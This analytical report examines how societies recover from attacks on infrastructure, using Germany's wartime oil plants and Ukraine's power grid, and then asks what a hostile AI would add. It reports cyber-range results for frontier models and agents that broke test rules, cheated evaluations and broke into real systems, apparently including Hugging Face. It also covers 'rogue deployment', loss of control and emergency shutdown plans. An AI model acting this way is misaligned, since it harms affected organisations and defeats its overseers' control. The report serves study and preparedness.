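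Ordinary disasters can't provide the missing data because after a hurricane or an earthquake, help arrives from places that were not hit. Danziger and Barabási tested a model of blackout repairs against millions of real outages, but a model of national recovery from nuclear war can't be tested this way because there has been no nuclear war between two large countries.

### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

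By late February 2026, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted nearly 6,000 Russian attacks on the country's energy system in four years of full-scale war (Matuszak 2026, *Racing against the next winter*, Centre for Eastern Studies, Warsaw). Attacks on power plants and the transmission grid intensified from October 2025, and some people went without electricity for more than 24 hours at a time.

Over that winter, the attacks damaged or destroyed plants with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. That is about half of the 17.6 GW the ministry had expected to have available at the start of the season, according to the IEA. Some of the damaged plants can be repaired, and the 9 GW may not all have been out of action at once.

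Loss of heat was the worst consequence in Kyiv. Many of the city's apartment buildings get hot water for their radiators from large plants that also generate electricity. Several times, about 6,000 of the roughly 11,000 buildings connected to this system had no heat for days, which affected an estimated 2 million people. Temperatures in many homes fell as low as 12°C. One plant was destroyed in early February, and about 1,100 buildings permanently lost their heat supply.

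Restoring the heat also caused damage. Workers had to drain the pipes when the supply failed, and old pipes often burst when hot water returned, flooding the flats. Matuszak also warns that repeatedly switching electrical equipment on and off wears it out. On 31 January, failures cascaded across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova. Even a blackout that ends within hours can therefore leave faults that cause another.

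Even so, Matuszak concludes that Russia significantly weakened the power system but failed to paralyse it. From mid-March, households had some days without electricity restrictions, and blackouts after new strikes lasted only a few hours. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) also found that Ukraine had avoided a collapse of the whole system but remained highly vulnerable.

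### What kept the electricity on

Imports were one of the main reasons. Ukraine was a net exporter of electricity as late as September 2025, but in February it imported 1.26 million MWh, an average of almost 1.9 GW, through connections that could carry 2.45 GW. Imports met about 20% of the country's electricity use over the winter. Spain's neighbours helped it restart in a day, but Ukraine's had to keep supplying power for months.

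This made Ukraine dependent on its neighbours' politics. Hungary, which supplied nearly half of Ukraine's electricity imports in February, and Slovakia threatened to cut off supplies in a dispute over Russian oil. Neither country cut them off, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies that Ukraine had rarely used. Ukraine plans to add 1.5 GW of connections with Romania, Poland and Slovakia over two years, which would make it less dependent on any one of them.

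Repair crews did much of the remaining work, and Russian strikes killed some of their members. Matuszak reports that crews can usually fix drone damage within several hours to half a day, because drones carry too little explosive to destroy larger facilities. Heavier missiles can do damage that takes months to repair. For the next winter, the Ukrainian government planned to repair or rebuild 4 GW of generating capacity and add 1.5 GW in small plants. Even if it did all this and lost no more capacity, Ukraine would have only about 14 GW, compared with the 17.6 GW it expected a year earlier.

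The gas industry recovered better. Strikes cut Ukraine's gas production by 40% for a time in February 2025 and by 40 to 60% at the beginning of October, yet annual output fell by only about 7%. Short interruptions reduce annual output only slightly if crews can repair the damage quickly. But the repairs were probably expensive. The largest producer made a loss that year, most likely because it had to buy equipment and spare parts. Matuszak cautions that there is little public information about the damage.

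Small generators powered many buildings during blackouts, but they used a lot of fuel. Ukraine has to import nearly all its petrol and diesel because its last working refinery has been put out of action. Fuel imports in February 2026 were almost 50% higher than a year before. Deliveries continued because traders bought from many countries, but war in Iran then raised the price of diesel in Ukraine by 35% in under a month. Generators still benefit hospitals that store fuel, even though they replace some dependence on the grid with dependence on fuel.

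Larger decentralised equipment helps too. The IEA describes six battery sites, opened in September 2025, that can together supply 600,000 homes for two hours. That is too short to cover a winter night, but it gives operators time to bring another source into use.

Foreign governments and lenders paid for much of Ukraine's fuel and repairs. In 2025 they covered 70% of the cost of gas imports by Naftogaz, the state gas company, and Ukraine expected them to provide about €5 billion for regional plans to keep electricity, heat, water and sewage services running. Without that money, Ukraine would have had less fuel and fewer spare parts.

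Repair and imports only limit the effects of damage. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) puts air defence first among the ways to protect energy infrastructure, followed by physical protection and better supply chains for equipment. That fits the German experience, in which repairers did well until Germany lost control of the air. Matuszak most feared a shortage of the missiles Ukraine uses to stop ballistic missiles.

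### Ukraine in late 2026

The situation in Ukraine had worsened again by the end of 2026. Russia had launched more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September, according to Ukrainian figures in ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Oleksandr Danylyuk, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage. On 4 December the grid operator extended round-the-clock power-cut schedules to most regions, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026).

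Crews still restored power to almost 15 million customers in November, according to the Ukrainian news digest *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (h.ua, 2026), though that total probably includes many customers who lost power more than once. This is consistent with Danylyuk because, as at the German oil plant, crews can restore service quickly after each attack while the system as a whole gets weaker.

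Experts expected Ukraine to have a shortfall of about 2.6 to 6 GW over the winter, according to LB.ua's *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026). High prices were also holding back imports from the European Union, since cross-border lines are of limited use to companies that cannot afford the electricity.

Scheduled power cuts are a sign of shortage, but also that operators still control the grid. Operators ration supply to keep essential facilities running and to avoid an uncontrolled blackout, after which they might need a black start. In early December 2026, Ukraine's power system was in serious difficulty but still working. Winter had barely begun, so it is too early to say whether repairers will keep up with the damage.

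### How far these cases apply to other attackers

Germany and Ukraine faced powerful states that could keep attacking for years. The Bombing Survey found that no single attack had permanently disabled an indispensable German industry. A terrorist group that can strike only once would probably struggle to do lasting damage to a whole country's ability to recover, though it could still do severe local harm.

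Germany's record in the 1940s is less reassuring for industries with few spare machines or stocks. German factories had idle machines and large stocks, whereas a modern power company may wait years for a large transformer. A country with few spares might recover more slowly than Germany did, even from a smaller attack, but it might recover faster if its neighbours sent equipment, as Ukraine's did. The German record is therefore a better guide to what helps recovery, such as stocks and substitutes, than to how much damage a country could withstand today.

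Ukraine has relied heavily on help from countries with working power plants, factories and banks. An attack that also hit those countries would remove much of that help, and neither case provides evidence about what would happen then. Nuclear weapons could do far more damage in a day than either country suffered in a year.

None of these attackers wanted to kill everyone, a case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider in their work on extinction. The Allies wanted Germany to surrender, and stopped bombing when it did. Even the American nuclear planners hoped to end a war by negotiation before it became total. We therefore can't rule out from the historical record that an attacker who wanted to leave no survivors would do better at preventing recovery.

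An attacker trying to prevent recovery would have to know what its victims needed to rebuild. The United States had a large intelligence service and years to study the question, yet its own reviewers admitted that they did not understand how rebuilding worked. Defenders also lack this knowledge, which makes it hard to tell which preparations matter most. But they can find out more by running exercises, inspecting stocks and asking repair crews what they ran short of last time.

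## What an adversarial AI would add to the threat

The attackers in Germany and Ukraine were governments with large armed forces. Some people who work on AI safety fear that a capable enough AI system could do comparable damage through computers, on its own initiative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes one fear among experts, that a rogue system could evade oversight and cripple infrastructure with a massive cyberattack.

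Short warnings like this leave out several steps. To conclude that an AI would attack a society's ability to recover, and succeed, someone has to accept four premises:

1. An AI in conflict with people would gain from weakening their response.
2. It could affect the systems involved.
3. The effect would outlast the workarounds people found.
4. The AI would not lose more than it gained, although it too needs power, hardware and maintenance.

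The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all four would be true only one time in 16. But they aren't independent, because a more capable AI would find it easier to get into computers, to defeat workarounds and to manage without people. If the premises were either all true or all false, the chance would be one in two. Nobody has good figures for either calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

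### Whether an AI would gain from it

An adversarial AI would add to the threat only if AI systems came into conflict with people. The evidence that AI systems act against their developers' wishes has grown quickly. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that agents working inside these companies could have started a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without anyone knowing, and that they had a reason to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

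Breaking rules is very different from being hostile to people in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been looking for material related to the test they were taking. They did not appear to be trying to stop anyone's recovery.

If an AI did have aims that people would try to stop, however, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' point about extinction would apply, because anything that does great damage has to get past the people responding to it. The AI would most want to hinder the people who could detect it and switch it off. These are mostly computer staff, who have little to do with ambulance crews or line crews, although all three groups need electricity and telephones.

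An open attack would also reveal that there was an enemy. An AI that could get what it wanted by staying unnoticed, or by being useful, would be worse off if it attacked. Such an attack is therefore plausible from an AI that is already in open conflict with people or expects to be soon, and doubtful from any other.

### What the December 2026 tests found

The evidence on whether an AI could get into the systems involved is newer and much stronger. The most important results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range AISI has built, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. It imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the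 UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
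| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the time taken to pass the test with the five months AISI had needed to build it. Nobody has published times for human attackers on the same network.

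The change since the spring is a better measure of progress. In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted attack route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Seven months later GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder network every time. AISI says both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. It says it had not seen this in its ranges before.

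Several of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies for public use.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders and responding.

The effects of other conditions are harder to judge. The models had no internet access, which probably held them back. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and that its next version will separately test breaking in from outside and moving around once inside.

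OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating.

The security company Irregular ran tests on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "elite".

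All this concerns office computers and common software. Power plants and waterworks also have control systems, and there is less public evidence about those. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries. That model is older than either Astra, so current models may well do better.

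### From a breached network to a lasting failure

Thesis9 notes that the Zero Energy test had no defenders, so it could not measure whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. An attacker would need to do all three to stop a society from recovering. It would also have to succeed in many organisations and keep succeeding after people had noticed.

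Most past cyberattacks have not caused lasting failures. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating power, and Ukrainian crews in 2015 restored power by hand within hours. The attack on Ireland's health service came closest, but hospitals kept treating urgent cases during the months of repairs.

The wartime record supports the same conclusion, since the Allies had to bomb German oil plants repeatedly to keep them shut. Unlike the crews who repaired those plants, defenders against a cyberattack can lock the attacker out, and their heavy equipment is usually intact.

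The strongest reason to think an AI would do better than past attackers is that it could attack more places. Skilled people are scarce, so human groups have to choose their targets. An AI run that costs $168 removes much of that limit. Recovery after a cyberattack relies heavily on outside help, such as the security firm and the soldiers who worked on Ireland's computers, and that help is limited. Mutual aid between power companies has the same weakness. An AI could also study people's workarounds and respond to them, as human attackers do, but perhaps faster.

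No one has observed this, so whether the effects would last is the least tested part of the argument. The remedies do not depend on who the attacker is. A hand-operated switch, an offline backup or a spare controller on a shelf works as well against an AI as against a criminal, because no intruder can reach it through the network.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, the American research organisation, examined the most extreme version of the threat in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether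 it would try.

The team concluded that even detonating all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors who might rebuild. It found engineered pandemics to be a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change was not such a threat, but a deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could be.

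Survivors matter so much to these results because very few would be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand would be enough. These figures are about the survival of the species and don't show whether anyone would have electricity or hospitals.

RAND's team found that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

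- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people to support it.

The last item is included because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. By then the AI would have lost the people who run its power plants and repair its computers. RAND's study therefore treats human recovery as something an AI would have to defeat deliberately, over a long period, while keeping its own power and computers running.

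Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. But he opposes halting AI development, because people would give up its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He favours measures that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and researching AI safety.

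### An AI that need not hurry

Critics replied that the study had used the wrong test, because people who seize power rarely kill everyone under them and usually show only enough force to end resistance. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered. The critics worried instead about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. An AI in that position could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The critics also objected that RAND had considered only three methods, when a system much cleverer than the researchers might find others.

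This is a good objection to taking comfort from RAND's findings. Extinction is difficult partly because it has to happen before people can organise, and an AI in secure control would face no such deadline. The Dutch comparison is weaker because the bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion, and Germany had an army on the ground to enforce the surrender. The critics also assume that people would never regain control after losing it, which is most of what they need to prove.

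However, their reply complicates the argument about recovery. An AI that expected to rule for a long time would have little reason to attack power grids, spare parts and repair crews, because it would rely on them itself. Attacking recovery makes the most sense for an AI that is still struggling for control, but such an AI is also the least able to do without people.

### The AI's own need for power and repairs

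AI models run on chips in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and depend on people to deliver spare parts, repair the cooling and replace failed machines. A system could keep running for years without replacement machines. If 5% failed each year, about 60% would still be working after ten years. Electricity would probably run short much sooner, because most power plants need fuel or regular attention. Backup generators help only until their fuel runs out, as at the telephone sites that failed after Hurricane Katrina.

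An AI that slowed the recovery of the grid would therefore be damaging its own supply. The systems that METR studied are far from being able to operate without people. A minimal rogue deployment would run without people's knowledge, but on a company's computers and with electricity that people supplied. Being able to hide from human staff does not mean a system can manage without them, and while it is hiding it depends on them to carry on as usual.

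An AI's dependence on power and repairs may not protect people in every case. The AI might persuade, pay or threaten enough people to keep working for it, and robots might one day do the maintenance. It might not care whether it survived if its aim did not require it to. It might also misjudge what it needed. Governments in past wars have taken actions that did them more harm than good. The dependence is a good reason to doubt that a well-informed AI would choose this kind of attack with today's technology, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

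### METR's review of current models

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

METR staff then checked the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

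The review was relatively light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

A risk that is low because models cannot do much will rise as they learn to do more, unless something else improves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. How quickly capabilities grow also matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had far more access, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold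 for automating AI research.

None of this assesses the Astra models, which are newer and come from another company. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that AI systems at the time could not cause people to lose control. Axios says AI would still have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting being shut down. The December tests suggest that getting into systems is becoming less of an obstacle, but they provide much less evidence about the other abilities.

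### Human attackers who use AI

People can use the same capabilities, and most of the doubts about an AI's motives do not apply to them. A hostile government, for example, does not need its victim's power grid in the way that an AI might.

In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*, warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

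An attack on a waterworks does not necessarily stop the water for long. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Criminals who want a ransom generally have a reason to let the victim recover once it has paid, but a state at war may have a reason to prevent recovery, as Ukraine has found.

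Safeguards on the best models slow such attackers down, since the public versions of the Astra models have protections that AISI switched off. The delay may be short, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, attackers could have an unrestricted model similar to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. But AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

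### Responders who depend on AI

AI could also weaken recovery without any attacker, if responders rely on a system that fails or becomes unavailable. This has already happened on a small scale, when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face and when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable that June. Access can also be uneven. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that at one point that year the US National Security Agency had Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work, but CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American infrastructure, did not.

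*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains how an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people could still cause worse accidents. If a large connected system depends on that AI, one failure may bring down the whole system at once. Suppose 50 hospitals each have their own scheduling software, which fails one day a year, on different days. They lose 50 hospital-days a year, and each time a neighbour can take urgent patients. If all 50 switch to a shared AI that fails for half a day a year, they lose half as many hospital-days, but this common cause takes out scheduling at every hospital on the same afternoon, so they can't rely on each other to take urgent patients.

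Planning skills can decay, just as the ability to run a grid by hand can. If a control room lets AI plan every repair, its staff may no longer know how to do it when the AI is unavailable. Regular practice without the AI would preserve the skill, and a second model from a different supplier would cover some failures. Both cost money every year, and managers may never see the benefit.

### Many crises at once

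Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how a catastrophe could happen without an AI takeover or a single responsible attacker. He assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable aims. He argues that AI will still cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to dangerous weapons and unemployment. He also argues that these harms will interact, doing much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total will be large enough to cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover its long-term potential.

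The claim about interaction fits what researchers know about repairs. In the earlier pump example, a storm broke 100 pumps, crews repaired ten a day, and villages lost 500 pump-days. Doubling the damage adds 1,500 pump-days to that loss, and halving the number of crews adds 500. If both happen, the villages lose 4,000 pump-days, an increase of 3,500 rather than the 2,000 obtained by adding the separate effects. In real disasters, the effects interact in less regular ways. After Hurricane Helene, false rumours did more harm because the storm had also cut telephone lines and roads.

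The step from "much worse" to "beyond recovery" is far bigger, and no recorded disaster directly supports it. Bales does not claim to prove it. He compares his method to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which looks for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring. He also deliberately leaves aside ways AI might help. His model is useful mainly because it includes ordinary harms among the threats to consider. An emergency planner who prepares only for one dramatic attack could fail to anticipate a year in which a cyberattack, a storm and a collapse in public trust each occupy some of the same people.

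### How AI helps defenders

The main counterargument is that defenders have AI too. It is already finding and fixing software flaws on a large scale. In November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI also cut the time Hugging Face needed to analyse its break-in from days to hours.

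Whether this is enough depends on how quickly each organisation installs the fixes. Suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 30 to install the fix, so the company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the company's to ten, the company is exposed for eight. But a small hospital that still takes 30 days is now exposed for 28. The NCSC similarly says that established security practices still work, but that organisations that neglect them have less margin for error.

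The agency's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's computer, while a hospital cannot let one experiment on its patient records. After the December tests, NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

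AI helps less with physical repairs, which are often delayed by something it cannot speed up. In the example of a burnt-out transformer, a company with no spare waited 136 weeks. An AI that cut the damage survey from a week to a day would shorten the wait by less than 1%. AI could help more where crews are waiting for information, such as one another's repair plans or the location of spare parts. Software that searched every inventory might have found the parts in the Puerto Rican warehouse sooner, if they had been recorded.

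## Plans for responding to an AI-caused emergency

Officials might have to respond to an AI-caused emergency before they know that an AI caused it. RAND explored this problem in 2025 with a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times with different people.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the four runs. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and begun to take over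 factories for unknown reasons.

The right response seemed to depend on who the attacker was. If it was China, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to be ready for a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they might want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and the government could hardly work closely with China while mobilising against it.

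Participants therefore looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have broken into. In every run they also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems those were, so they started from the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to unplug first.

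All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, because they thought the agents might have damaged the existing systems beyond easy recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have got into the telephone networks too, so officials would need another secure way to communicate. Communications are no less important than backups, because every group's response relied on coordinating with companies and foreign governments. Hurricane Katrina showed how quickly a response suffers when people cannot reach one another.

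Participants also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

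### What a role-playing exercise can establish

A game is useful when nobody yet knows which questions matter. A planner working alone might have written a single response to a large cyberattack without realizing that it would be wrong if the attacker turned out to be an AI.

The exercise can't establish how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote the attack into the story. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large. Many participants said current capabilities would be insufficient, but they were judging an invented attack that had already spread across the world.

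The groups were also small, and the number of officials in each varied widely. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Another run had one official among its 12 participants. RAND chose people partly for their knowledge of or interest in AI, so a typical cabinet might see the problem differently. All four groups also read nearly the same briefing, which makes their agreement less impressive.

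A discussion also doesn't test equipment. Participants can ask for a backup system, but as with black-start plants, someone has to switch it on to find out whether it works. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants can identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those groups with the earlier ones would give better evidence of what helps than asking people what they want.

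In three later exercises, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France practised responding to criminals who used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold. They also had no assessment of which essential services were most exposed, so they could not decide which to help first. The same two gaps would slow the response to an uncontrolled AI, although that would be a different threat.

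### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

In July 2025, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that AI companies' safety frameworks did not specify when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also disagreed about what the warning signs were.

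Somani and colleagues propose measures for detection, escalation and containment. Governments and developers would first agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would then write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, while governments would consider making incident reports mandatory and would protect employees who speak up. Developers would also prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

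Much of this builds on earlier work about the United States. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered three hypothetical emergencies: an AI that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. They assessed the federal government's ability to detect and respond to each. Their ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by specialists, an AI emergency unit, regular drills, and written plans with predefined triggers. They also noted that the National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

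The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has since proposed a scale for such triggers. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where people can no longer correct the system and it causes large-scale harm. Between these, the level rises as warning signs move from the laboratory into everyday use and become more common.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, and it was a single incident outside the laboratory, which suggests Level 2. But it did measurable harm, which the scale lists under Level 4. A government that tied emergency powers to these levels would first have to decide how to classify such incidents, or its officials would repeat the debate that delayed the Europeans.

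### When regaining control is costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed framework for responding once an emergency has been detected. It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and recovering, but if it is impossible, no response plan will help and only work done beforehand is useful.

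Planning for an AI-caused emergency consists of moving as many cases as possible from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, power plants and grids could have hand-operated shutdown switches that nobody can bypass through a computer network. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received permission from a system under human control. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not need to outsmart a very capable AI if physical and mathematical limits stop it. He accepts that an AI might still persuade someone to help it, which a switch cannot prevent.

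Leaders in an emergency could not know whether they had lost control temporarily or permanently until they had tried hard to regain it. If they wrongly guessed that the loss was permanent, they might give up too soon. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to build in advance than for guiding decisions during an emergency.

For cases in which people can regain control, Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by how much disruption they justify:

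| Class | Disruption justified | Examples of the response to a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, or isolating a single data centre |
| 1 | Significant limits | Shutting down groups of data centres, or disconnecting networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and stopping factories |

Accidents need a different response. If many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Operators can reset it once they have fixed the cause. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher wants officials to approve each measure and keep it in place until they are sure the threat is gone. He admits the boundaries between his classes are vague. He also does not cover how anyone would detect the incident or how countries would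 coordinate, although one country would struggle to contain an AI running in many.

### The harm an emergency shutdown would do

Cutting off electricity or the internet might stop an AI, but people depend on both. Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Even losing digital networks for several days could severely disrupt supply chains. Puerto Rico's experience after Hurricane Maria suggests how deadly interrupted medical care can be.

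The shutdown might also have to last a long time. If officials restored power while copies of the AI survived, it could start again. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to remove the threat before they relax the measures, and for a hostile AI that could take far longer than carrying out the shutdown.

A long shutdown would make the restart harder too, because substation batteries would run down. If a government disconnected networks as well as power, grid staff without separate voice links would struggle to reach one another, as they did in Spain. If someone could identify the data centres involved, shutting down only those would avoid both problems.

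Gruetzemacher's rule is that a shutdown is justified when the incident does about as much damage as the shutdown would. Suppose a power shutdown would kill 2,000 people but would certainly stop an AI that would otherwise kill 100,000. Counting only expected deaths, leaders should order the shutdown if they think the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, they would need to think the threat was more than 4% likely to be real.

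Now suppose hospitals have fuel for their generators and households have food and medicine, so the same shutdown would kill 500 people. The threshold falls from 2% to 0.5%. This is why Gruetzemacher thinks stronger supplies would make such decisions easier. Leaders who expect their own order to cause a catastrophe may hesitate until it is too late. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. Medicines, electricity and, in cold countries, natural gas also need attention.

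A lower threshold also means more mistakes. Leaders who acted whenever the chance reached 0.5% could be wrong up to 199 times in 200, and each mistake would kill 500 people. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but he concedes that leaders may not be able to get it quickly. Stocks of food and fuel make a false alarm less deadly but don't help anyone recognise one, so better detection is still needed.

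He also calls such preparation politically "tractable", unlike slowing AI development. It is certainly less controversial, but governments have still not done it. By his own account, no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and the United States has debated a national transformer reserve for years without building one.

### Whether resilience could deter an AI

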